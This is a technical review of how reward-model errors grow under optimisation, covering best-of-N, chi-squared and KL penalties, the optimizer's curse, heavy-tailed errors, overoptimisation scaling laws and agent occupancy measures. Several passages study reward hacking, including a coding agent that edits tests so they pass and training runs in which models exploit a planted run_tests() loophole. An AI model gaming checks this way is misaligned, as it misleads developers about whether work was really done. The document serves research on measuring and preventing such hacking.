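Even with the best N, best-of-N can fall short of the optimal rate. Choosing N to balance the two terms gives a loss of order (C ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, while the limit for all algorithms is of order (C ε²)^(1/2). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, these are 0.1 and 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does no better than the slower rate for any N. They also prove that best-of-N with a tuned N nearly achieves the faster rate if the comparator's largest weight is not much greater than its coverage coefficient.

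### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, inference-time pessimism, that achieves the optimal rate. It approximately samples from the policy that maximises the expected score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence. That policy gives each response the weight

w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β),

where λ is the value that makes the weights average one. The algorithm draws N responses from the base policy, uses their scores to estimate λ, and accepts a response with probability proportional to its weight. A larger N makes the sampling more accurate without making the target policy more extreme. The guarantee therefore never deteriorates as N grows, although actual performance can fall towards the guaranteed level.

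The optimal β is about ε/√C, which is 0.024 in the running example when the comparator is "always give A". The resulting policy gives C only 1.8% of the time and has a true reward of 0.591, however large N is.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had already used a chi-squared penalty in training. Its guarantees also depend on how well the data cover a single comparator policy, rather than every policy the algorithm might consider.

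A KL penalty instead makes the weight proportional to exp(r̂/β), which grows exponentially with the score. In the running example, a weak KL penalty gives C too much weight and a strong one leaves too much on B, so no value of β gives a true reward above about 0.575. The chi-squared penalty reaches 0.598 at its best. Huang and colleagues note that the KL-penalised policy can fail to achieve the optimal rate for every choice of β.

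### Why a limit on KL is not enough

The coverage coefficient is always at least exp(KL), so a bound on coverage also bounds the KL divergence, but not the other way round. Suppose a policy copies the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular long response, which has probability e^(−100) under the base policy. The KL divergence is only about 0.95 nats, because it averages the log-weight, which is about 95 on that response and close to zero on the rest. The coverage coefficient averages the weight itself, so it is about 10³⁹.

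This policy's mean error can't exceed 0.01 if the reward model is right about everything else and no error exceeds 1. A larger KL budget allows a much larger mean error. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million by 1 and is otherwise exact, so its root-mean-square error on labelled data is 0.001. A policy with a KL of 5 nats can give the overrated responses 41% of the time, for a mean error of 0.41. If the developer instead limited the coverage coefficient to e⁵, or about 148, the mean error could not exceed about 0.012.

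So a KL limit restricts the mean error when errors are bounded, but the restriction tightens very slowly as bad responses become rarer. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, a policy with the same KL could still give them 27% of the time. If errors have heavy tails, the KL limit can fail to restrict the mean error at all.

### Tests on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on GSM8K, a set of about 1,000 short school mathematics problems. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so they could measure it exactly. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem from each base model and repeatedly drew subsamples from these. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy at N = 8,192, relative to the base model, for the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

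| Base model | Best-of-N, smallest | Pessimism, smallest | Best-of-N, largest | Pessimism, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made every base model worse, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the largest, best-of-N beat pessimism every time, and for Mistral-7B it did so by far more than the standard errors of about 1.8 points. On a sample problem, the largest reward model scored its top right answer above every wrong one, so a larger N could only help. In such cases, pessimism worsens the results without preventing any loss.

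The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but kept N fixed. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performed about as well as their algorithm, which they attribute to the all-or-nothing reward. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the ideal comparator gives every correct response the same weight, 1/p. Its largest weight therefore equals its coverage coefficient, which is the condition under which best-of-N is nearly optimal. The experiments confirm that a large N can do harm, but they can't test the predicted gap between the two algorithms when both are well tuned. A small trial on open-ended prompts, where a gap might appear, was too noisy to separate them.

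The results also show how pessimistic the coverage bound can be. At N = 8,192 the square root of the coverage coefficient is 64, so for errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is uninformative whenever the error on labelled data is above 0.016. Yet the worst fall in accuracy in the table was 12%, and the better reward model produced large gains.

### Measuring the error by pairs

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. They measure the reward model's error by its pairwise ranking error under the base policy, ε_pw, with a half-penalty if only the score or only the true reward is tied. They judge a policy by its win-rate against the base policy. Their counterpart to the coverage bound limits how much the reward model misstates that win-rate:

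|predicted win-rate − true win-rate| ≤ M ε_pw + E_μ[(w − M)₊], for any M ≥ 1.

Here (w − M)₊ is the amount by which a weight exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. The bound comes from reweighting the policy's response in each pair and splitting its weight into the part up to M and the excess. The first part multiplies the chance of a disagreement by at most M. The excess counts in full, because a disagreement can lose at most one win.

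In the running example, ε_pw is 0.002, and M = 1 gives a limit of 0.501. The reward model predicts a win-rate of 0.824 for the optimised policy, but the true win-rate is 0.325. The difference is 0.499, just below the limit.

For best-of-N, the weights never exceed N, so the error is at most N ε_pw. Sriraman and Block use this limit to bound the loss in win-rate, then prove that every algorithm loses about as much in some cases. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

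The two papers measure both the reward model's error and the policy's success differently, so their results don't contradict each other. The measure of success explains most of the disagreement. Best-of-N fails under expected reward when rare responses are worth far more than the rest, and these responses hardly affect a win-rate. Suppose one response in 10,000 solves a problem and is worth 1, while all others are worth less than 0.1. If the ranking is right, best-of-20 wins about 95% of comparisons with the base policy. Finding the solution would add only about five percentage points to the win-rate, but it would raise the reward at least tenfold. Only a developer who cares about the reward has a reason to raise N into the thousands, where the reward model's errors do the most damage. When every reward is either 0 or 1, the two objectives are equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-N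 close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block regard the earlier result as an artefact of its assumptions. Their view is reasonable for a chatbot that developers judge by user preferences, but less convincing where a few responses could do serious harm, because a disastrous response and a slightly inferior one each count as a single lost comparison. A small ε_pw also does not limit E_π[e], because ε_pw depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A bound on the mean error should therefore use the squared error, and a bound on the win-rate should use the pairwise error.

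Best-of-N still gets worse under their measure if N is too large. They propose drawing N responses and choosing one at random from the top-scoring 1/M, which caps the weights at about M. With M = 10 in the running example, the true reward stays near 0.595 however large N becomes. They also prove that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than this one when win-rate is the objective.

The guarantees weaken if the opponent is not the base policy. The pairwise error term grows by a factor of L, the largest value, over all responses, of the opponent's probability divided by the base policy's. Public leaderboards often use a strong model such as GPT-4 as the opponent, and it may write responses that the base policy almost never produces, so L could be very large.

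### What the bounds require from the labels

A developer can calculate or estimate the coverage coefficient without labels. The other input is the reward model's error relative to the true reward, either squared or pairwise, which the theorems take as given. The tuning rules also require this error, ε, because the best β depends on it and on the comparator's coverage, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the N at which best-of-N starts to do harm may be impossible to know for a particular prompt.

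Label noise inflates the estimated error. If graded ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the true reward, even a perfect reward model appears to have a root-mean-square error of 0.2. The bound for best-of-64 is then 1.14 instead of zero. Collecting two ratings per response with independent noise solves this problem, because the product of the two apparent errors averages e².

Pairwise labels have a similar difficulty. Suppose annotators pick the worse response 20% of the time, regardless of the pair. A reward model with an ε_pw of 1% disagrees with them on 20.6% of pairs, and a perfect one disagrees on 20%. Telling the two models apart takes roughly 18,000 comparisons, even if the developer knows the annotators' error rate exactly. At N = 64, even an ε_pw of 1% allows the win-rate to be wrong by up to 0.64.

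Rare errors are the hardest to deal with. If 1,000 labels in the running example include no C, the estimated mean squared error is zero, and so is the bound. A careful developer would use an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate. If no error can exceed 1 and none appears in 1,000 labels, the 95% upper confidence limit on the mean squared error is about 0.003. Multiplying the square root of that limit by 15.82 gives a bound of 0.87.

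In general, guaranteeing a mean error below t this way takes about 3C/t² labels, all free of errors. For t = 0.05, that is about 39,000 labels for best-of-64 and 300,000 for the optimised policy in the running example. The optimised policy could never pass, because about 300 of the 300,000 labels would be Cs.

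## Why does optimisation seek out the errors?

The coverage bound allows for the worst shift that a given coverage coefficient permits, and most changes to a policy are much less harmful. If a developer retrains a language model to write more formally, the reward model's mean error on its outputs is about as likely to fall as to rise. Training a policy to maximise r̂ tends to raise the error because it moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, some of which score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

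By the reweighting identity, the change in mean error between two policies that face the same prompts is a covariance:

E_π[e] − E_μ[e] = Cov_μ(w, e).

The mean error changes only if weights and errors vary together. For the formal tone, any covariance between them is a coincidence. For best-of-N, the weight rises with the score, which is r* + e, so the covariance is positive whenever the reward model overrates high-scoring responses more than low-scoring ones. In the running example, the covariance is 0.4491.

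### A normal model of selection

Suppose that, under the base policy, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_r², the error is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_e², and the two are independent. The score r̂ = r* + e then has variance σ_r² + σ_e². Among responses with a score of s, the average error is

E[e | r̂ = s] = s · σ_e² / (σ_r² + σ_e²).

The error takes a fixed share of every high score, equal to its share of the variance. Best-of-N returns a response whose score averages a_N standard deviations, where a_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The expected error of the selected response is therefore

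a_N · σ_e² / √(σ_r² + σ_e²).

The table's units are standard deviations of the true reward. The first reward model has σ_e = 0.5 and ranks 85% of the base policy's pairs correctly. The second has σ_e = 1 and ranks 75% correctly.

| N | a_N | True reward, 85% model | Error, 85% model | True reward, 75% model | Error, 75% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
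| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 0.52 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.53 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Neither reward model has any mean error under the base policy. Selection alone creates it, and it keeps growing with N.

The error is still far below the worst case. With the 75% model and a KL budget of 5 nats, the policy that maximises the score has a mean error of 2.24, while the coverage bound for the same policy is 148. For a budget K, such a policy raises the mean score by √(2K) standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues prove that a KL budget limits the gain in a normally distributed reward to σ√(2K), and trace the square root to earlier work on selection bias in data analysis. The same argument limits the mean error here to σ_e√(2K), or 3.16. Training the policy on the errors themselves would reach that limit, and training it on the score reaches 71% of it.

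### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choices between projects or investments. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even if every option's estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average. Their 2007 correction to the paper gives the average size of this disappointment for three options. If all three are equally good, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. With true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

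The choice may be sound even when the estimate of its value is wrong. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the problem to the estimate of how well the chosen option will do. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise separates picking the best option from valuing it, and notes that someone who only wants to minimise regret needs to pick the right option. In the normal model, taking the highest score is the best use of the scores and true reward rises at every N, but the forecast of that reward is wrong.

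Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the normal model, this means multiplying each score by σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_e²), which is 0.8 for the 85% model. The corrected score equals the average true reward of the responses that receive it, so its mean error is zero under best-of-N and any other policy whose weights depend only on the prompt and the score.

So a reward model that is calibrated at every score on every prompt avoids the curse, at least for such policies. Calibration is difficult at the top of the range. In the running example, it would require lowering C's score from 1.0 to 0.1, which a developer can't know without a label on C. Under the normal model, an analyst can work out the correction for very high scores from ordinary ones, but only because the model assumes that the error's share stays the same as scores rise.

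### Reusing labels after selection

Suppose 64 responses all have a true reward of 0.5. An annotator rates each one once, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reward model reproduces the ratings exactly. The highest-scoring response gets 0.97 on average, so the reward model overrates it by 0.47. If the developer checks the score against the rating that produced it, the measured error is zero. A second, independent rating of the chosen response would reveal the error.

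A reward model's scores absorb some of the noise in its training labels, even if it doesn't memorise every label. Optimisation then favours the responses for which that noise was positive. Reweighting can't undo this, because the proof that the importance-weighted estimate is unbiased assumes the target policy was fixed before the labels were drawn. If the policy was optimised against a reward model trained on those labels, the weights depend on the same noise as the measured errors.

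Using labels only to choose between policies also biases the estimate of the chosen policy's reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and held-out labels estimate each one's true reward with independent errors and a standard error of 0.02. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.037 on average. If all the estimates use the same labelled responses, their errors tend to be positively correlated, which makes the bias smaller.

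A simple accept-or-reject rule has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers performance by δ, measured with normal noise whose standard deviation is also δ. The measurement is unbiased, but the developer keeps the change only when it appears to help, which happens 16% of the time. The measured effect of a kept change is then too high by 1.53δ on average, so a loss of δ looks like a gain of about half of δ.

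Sample splitting solves these problems if the developer reserves one set of labels for training the reward model, another for choosing the policy, and a third for a single estimate once the policy is final. An estimate from the second set would be biased because the policy was chosen partly on the noise in those labels. Splitting leaves fewer labels for each purpose, and if the developer changes the policy after seeing the final estimate, the third set becomes another selection set.

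Splitting the sample does not correct for the shift in distribution. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with no noise, in which an analyst chooses how strong a treatment to give. The historical data come from random assignment, the analyst splits the sample, and the fitted model is accurate, stable and calibrated on that data. The model recommends the strongest treatment and predicts more than half the best possible outcome, but the actual outcome is zero. The fitted model has the wrong shape, and optimisation picks the treatment strength where this matters most. Similarly, in the running example, fresh labels on the base policy's responses are free of selection bias but may not include any C.

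Splitting also does not remove biases that every split shares. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that when options have different biases, the winner is selected on bias as well as noise. If all the annotators overrate confident answers, a policy that sounds more confident looks better in every split.

### Light and heavy tails

The harm from selection depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for a power law but not for a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, with almost no gain in true reward.

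Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the probability of errors above t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses are rare, but each contributes an error of more than t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log[ (c/t) / P(e > t) ].

For a heavy-tailed error, the log grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls to zero as t increases. The table shows two policies with c = 1 for an error that exceeds x with probability x⁻³, for x above 1. It also shows the most that the same KL would allow if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

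| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL (nats) | Rise in mean error | Limit for normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1.5 | 0.007 |

The two kinds of error have a similar spread on ordinary data (the power-law error has a standard deviation of about 0.9), so a developer who knew only the spread on labelled data could not tell which case applied.

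By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no maximum.

They obtain the same contrast for a policy that accepts any response scoring above a threshold. When two independent quantities have a very large sum and one has a much heavier tail, that one nearly always makes up most of the sum. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. With the power-law error, responses that score above 10 have an average true reward of only about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03, barely better than the average response. With a normal error of equal variance, the figures are about 5 and 50.

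Best-of-N limits the damage because it makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. For these rewards, the expected reward under best-of-N grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ), so it can't become arbitrarily large while the KL divergence from the base policy stays tiny. The selected responses may still score highly almost entirely because of reward model error.

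Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13 nats but would raise the mean score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the researchers measured scores rather than errors, and no search can cover every possible sequence. Bounding or clipping the score removes heavy tails but can create new errors when the true reward has heavy tails, as trading profits do.

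### Adapting to the tail of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use "heavy tail" differently. They rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many of a prompt's responses score close to the maximum. Their analysis favours cautious selection when the tail is heavy and aggressive selection when high scores are rare.

The method draws N responses and measures the gap between each score and 1. For each of the top √N responses, it takes the log of how many times smaller that response's gap is than the gap of the response ranked just below this group. The average of these logs, the Hill estimate, sets a parameter α between 1 and 2. The selection rule is the one implied by a KL penalty at α = 1 and by a chi-squared penalty at α = 2. The scores alone therefore determine how cautious the selection is for each prompt.

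In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the method reached higher peaks in true reward than the fixed chi-squared rule, and its true reward did not later decline as it did with best-of-N. The tests used three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. Hsu and colleagues warn that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and can be inaccurate when the distribution of scores has several separate peaks.

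The estimate also doesn't measure whether a high score is deserved. Suppose C in the running example scored 0.99 and 64 draws included one C. The Hill estimate would be 0.46 instead of 0, and with the setting from one of the paper's experiments, α would rise from 1 to 1.82. That extra caution is right for C, but the method would apply the same caution to a response that deserved its 0.99.

### Why true reward can fall

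If the reward model's errors are normal and independent of true reward, true reward keeps rising with the score, so such errors can't explain reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes this point about its own results, in which true reward rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the true reward explains the fall. They describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only among responses of middling quality. Even though all the tails are light, the highest scores go to middling responses that the reward model has overrated, so true reward levels off no more than one standard deviation above average.

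Errors among the best responses can do more harm than errors among the worst. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that reverse the order of the best responses with ones that reverse the order of the worst. Suppose the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model reverses the order within either the top half or the bottom half. Either way, it ranks 75% of pairs correctly and has the same squared error. The table gives the true reward under best-of-N for each case.

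| N | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The two are indistinguishable at N = 2, but at N = 64 one has lost nearly all its gains and the other is close to perfect. *Chasing the Tail* found the same pattern: errors at the top of the reward range looked tolerable at a small KL before the win rate collapsed.

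The type of optimiser also matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small exact example with two reward models, both with a largest error of 0.9. The first overrates rare, bad outputs. Under best-of-N, true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10, while under a restricted optimiser that could adjust only one feature, it ended at 0.60. The second reward model overrates an output that is already common, and the restricted optimiser reduced true reward to 0.04. Restricting the optimiser is therefore a poor safeguard when the reward model overrates outputs that the policy already produces often.

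### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* put numbers on the rise and fall in 2022. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers optimised language models against smaller ones with between 3 million and 3 billion. With d = √KL, the true reward relative to the initial policy followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d).

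The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The first term grows in proportion to √KL, as in the normal model, and the second causes the decline. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

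Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats. Its predictions held when they tested it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula's two constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

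Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the KL at which one method peaks doesn't apply to the other. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the reward model's score without improving the true reward, so it increased the mean error.

The formulas describe the true reward, not the reward error, and the researchers couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the reward model's own score. A developer could estimate the error by subtracting a fitted true-reward curve from the policy's measured score, but fitting that curve requires trusted labels at several KL distances. In these experiments, the large reward model supplied those labels automatically. The researchers also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

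*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula still fitted, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL.

In a theory by Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain is proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, so a developer should raise the budget only in proportion to log M. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and measured the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with each. For their smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A line in log M explained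 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. Returns diminish quickly under either form. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, for example, raises √log M by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-N and reweighted samples, not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Each round of labelling and retraining also helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the distance d into k rounds adds β d log k to the true reward, if the constants stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study of such retraining that found slower overoptimisation and shrinking gains. It also calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective. That is too strong, because neither independent light-tailed errors nor the reversed bottom half in the table produces any decline.

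### Can the onset be forecast?

For best-of-N, a developer can label a fixed pool of the base policy's responses and see how true reward changes towards the top of the score ranking. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this to set a rule for the largest safe N and validates the rule on held-out data. The rule requires labelled outcomes and enough top-scoring responses in the pool to show a decline in true reward.

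Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because the policy's own outputs determine what it learns next. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole the researchers had left in. In most runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, and the model could write that function itself. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the loophole.

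The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the threshold. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all changed the onset, which also varied between runs with identical settings. Sampling more responses per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because a rare hack then appears sooner in training.

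SimHack is a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else for each problem. At each simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities and then updates them for every problem, using rules fitted to a few real runs. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast when hacking would begin in a model with 4 billion under eight sets of training settings. Its forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the median of five real training runs. The rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85.

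One of the eight settings had an error of exactly zero for both methods. The researchers record the final training step as the onset when a run never reaches the threshold, so hacking probably never took over in that setting. Without that setting, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The forecasts were still useful for choosing problem orders. Four new orders that Deng and colleagues chose using the simulator delayed the onset in real training by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

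Hacking rates are closely related to the mean reward error here. The training reward gives three points for passing either the real tests or the loophole check, so a response that passes only the loophole check gets three points too many. If half of the responses did this, the mean error would be 1.5 points.

But SimHack needs a way to detect the hacks. The researchers labelled every response in the reference runs by running it against a hidden set of correct tests and checking any tests the model had written. The simulator also needs reference runs on the same problems with the same loophole. In the running example, a developer who could label C as a hack would already know about the reward model's error, and would learn from the forecast only when the policy was likely to find it.

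## What changes when the policy acts over many steps or its users change?

So far we have assumed that a policy gives one response to each prompt and that the response doesn't affect the next prompt. An agent that repairs software or manages a patient's insulin takes many actions in a row, and each one affects the state it faces next. Optimising such an agent changes which states it reaches as well as what it does in them, so its reward model may have to score states that no annotator saw.

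### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and action over a whole episode. For an episode of H steps it is

d_π(s, a) = (1/H) Σ_t P_π(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the share of all steps at which the policy is in state s and takes action a. For tasks with no fixed end, theorists usually give later steps less weight through a discount factor γ below 1. Either way, the reward model's mean error per step is E[e] over d_π, so the occupancy measure takes over the role of the policy distribution.

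Suppose a coding agent first either fixes a bug or edits the tests so that they pass, and then submits its work. The labelling policy edits the tests in 0.01% of episodes, and the optimised policy in 5%. The reward model scores everything correctly except submissions with edited tests, which it overrates by 0.9.

A set of 1,000 labelled episodes has a 90% chance of containing no edited tests. The optimised policy's mean error is 0.0225 per step, 500 times the labelling policy's, because it reaches the state where the tests have been edited more often. Both policies always submit at the second step, so the importance weight of that action is 1, and comparing their behaviour in that state would show no difference.

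### Weights for whole episodes

Like the weight of a long response, the importance weight of an episode is a product, here of the weights of its actions. The environment's own probabilities cancel, because both policies face the same environment. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, show how fast such products grow when an agent walks around a circle of states. The labelling policy steps clockwise with probability ρ and the target policy with probability 1 − ρ. After T steps the coverage coefficient is A^T, where

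A = [ρ³ + (1 − ρ)³] / [ρ(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.6, A is only 1.17, but the coefficient reaches about 2,200 over 50 steps and about 5 million over 100. At 50 steps, 10,000 labelled episodes are worth four or five fresh ones. Self-normalising the weights doesn't stop the exponential growth. Weighting each reward only by the actions up to that point lowers the variance, but the weights on late rewards still include almost the whole product.

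On the circle, the two policies are mirror images and spend the same share of their time in every state. Liu and colleagues therefore weight single steps instead of episodes:

E_{d_π}[e] = E_{d_μ}[ (d_π(s)/d_μ(s)) · (π(a | s)/μ(a | s)) · e(s, a) ],

where d_π(s) is the share of steps that the policy spends in state s. The state ratio is 1 everywhere on the circle and the action ratio is either 1.5 or 0.67, so the coverage coefficient stays at 1.17 however long the walk lasts.

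A developer usually knows the action probabilities but has to estimate the state ratio. In the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it, so under the correct state weights w, the average of w(s) · π(a | s)/μ(a | s) over the logged steps that lead to any state s′ must equal w(s′). Logs seldom contain many steps into exactly the same state, so the method searches for weights under which no function from a flexible class can detect a violation of this equality. This search uses no rewards, so cheap, unlabelled episodes can supply the data. A developer who can run the new agent can more easily train a classifier to tell the two policies' states apart and convert its odds into the state ratio.

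In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the method was almost as accurate as running the target policy. It improved as episodes grew longer, while the product-based estimators got worse. The policies were similar, though, since the target had trained for 1,000 iterations and the most distant labelling policy for 950.

State ratios avoid the product of per-step ratios but still require overlap, and the theorems assume that the labelling policy visits every state. In the coding example, the ratio for the edited-tests state is 500, and the method would need as many visits to that state as any other method would. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier proofs that, in the worst case, every estimator's error depends exponentially on the horizon.

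The gain also depends on how the developer describes a state. Position is a useful summary on the circle because different walks can lead to the same position. For a language model, the state is usually the entire transcript, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Its occupancy is then a product of token probabilities, and the ratio is the same product as before. With a shorter description, such as the current contents of a code repository, different histories could lead to the same state. But the developer can safely use that description only if the reward model's error depends on nothing else in the transcript.

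### A bound from correlation

Occupancy measures also extend the coverage bound to agents. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measure the quality of a reward model by correlation instead of squared error. They call a reward model an r-correlated proxy if its scores have a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

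Let Ĝ be the gain in average score over the base policy and G the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. If the new policy stays within the base policy's support, then

G ≥ (1/r) · [Ĝ − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. To prove it, they put both rewards on a standard scale and subtract r times the true reward from the score. Under the base policy, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz step behind the coverage bound then limits how far its average can move.

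In the running example with responses A, B and C, the correlation under the base policy is 0.979. The bound guarantees that the optimised policy's true reward is at least 0.349, and the actual value is 0.35. But the guarantee depends on knowing this correlation. A labelled sample with no C responses would give an estimated correlation of 1, and the lower bound on true reward would be 0.80.

Maximising the right-hand side gives a training objective of the score minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the scores. If the developer can push the bound above zero, the true reward must have risen. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a positive bound isn't always possible. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a task in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy makes the bound positive.

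### Penalising states or actions

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state. For a single response to a prompt, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures, because the policy doesn't influence the prompt. Over many steps, the two comparisons can give different results, because the policy's actions affect which states it visits later.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that a small change in a policy's actions can cause a large change in the states it visits. Their example is an agent that can leave a good state for a bad one but can never return. Suppose the base policy leaves with probability 1% at each step, the new policy leaves with probability 2%, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but in the paper's construction, the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises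 from a half to two thirds. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, the proxy score rises while true reward falls. They prove that no penalty from a broad family of action divergences can rule out such cases, however the developer scales it.

Their glucose simulator is a less artificial case. The proxy reward there overweights the cost of insulin, so the optimised policy gives slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

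The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with chi-squared penalties of each kind at their best strength. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
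| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty performed best in all four tests, by a wide margin for glucose and a narrow one for traffic. In the pandemic simulator it prevented the collapse but recovered little of the possible gain. In a fifth test, on single responses from a language model, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, from a base of 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs.

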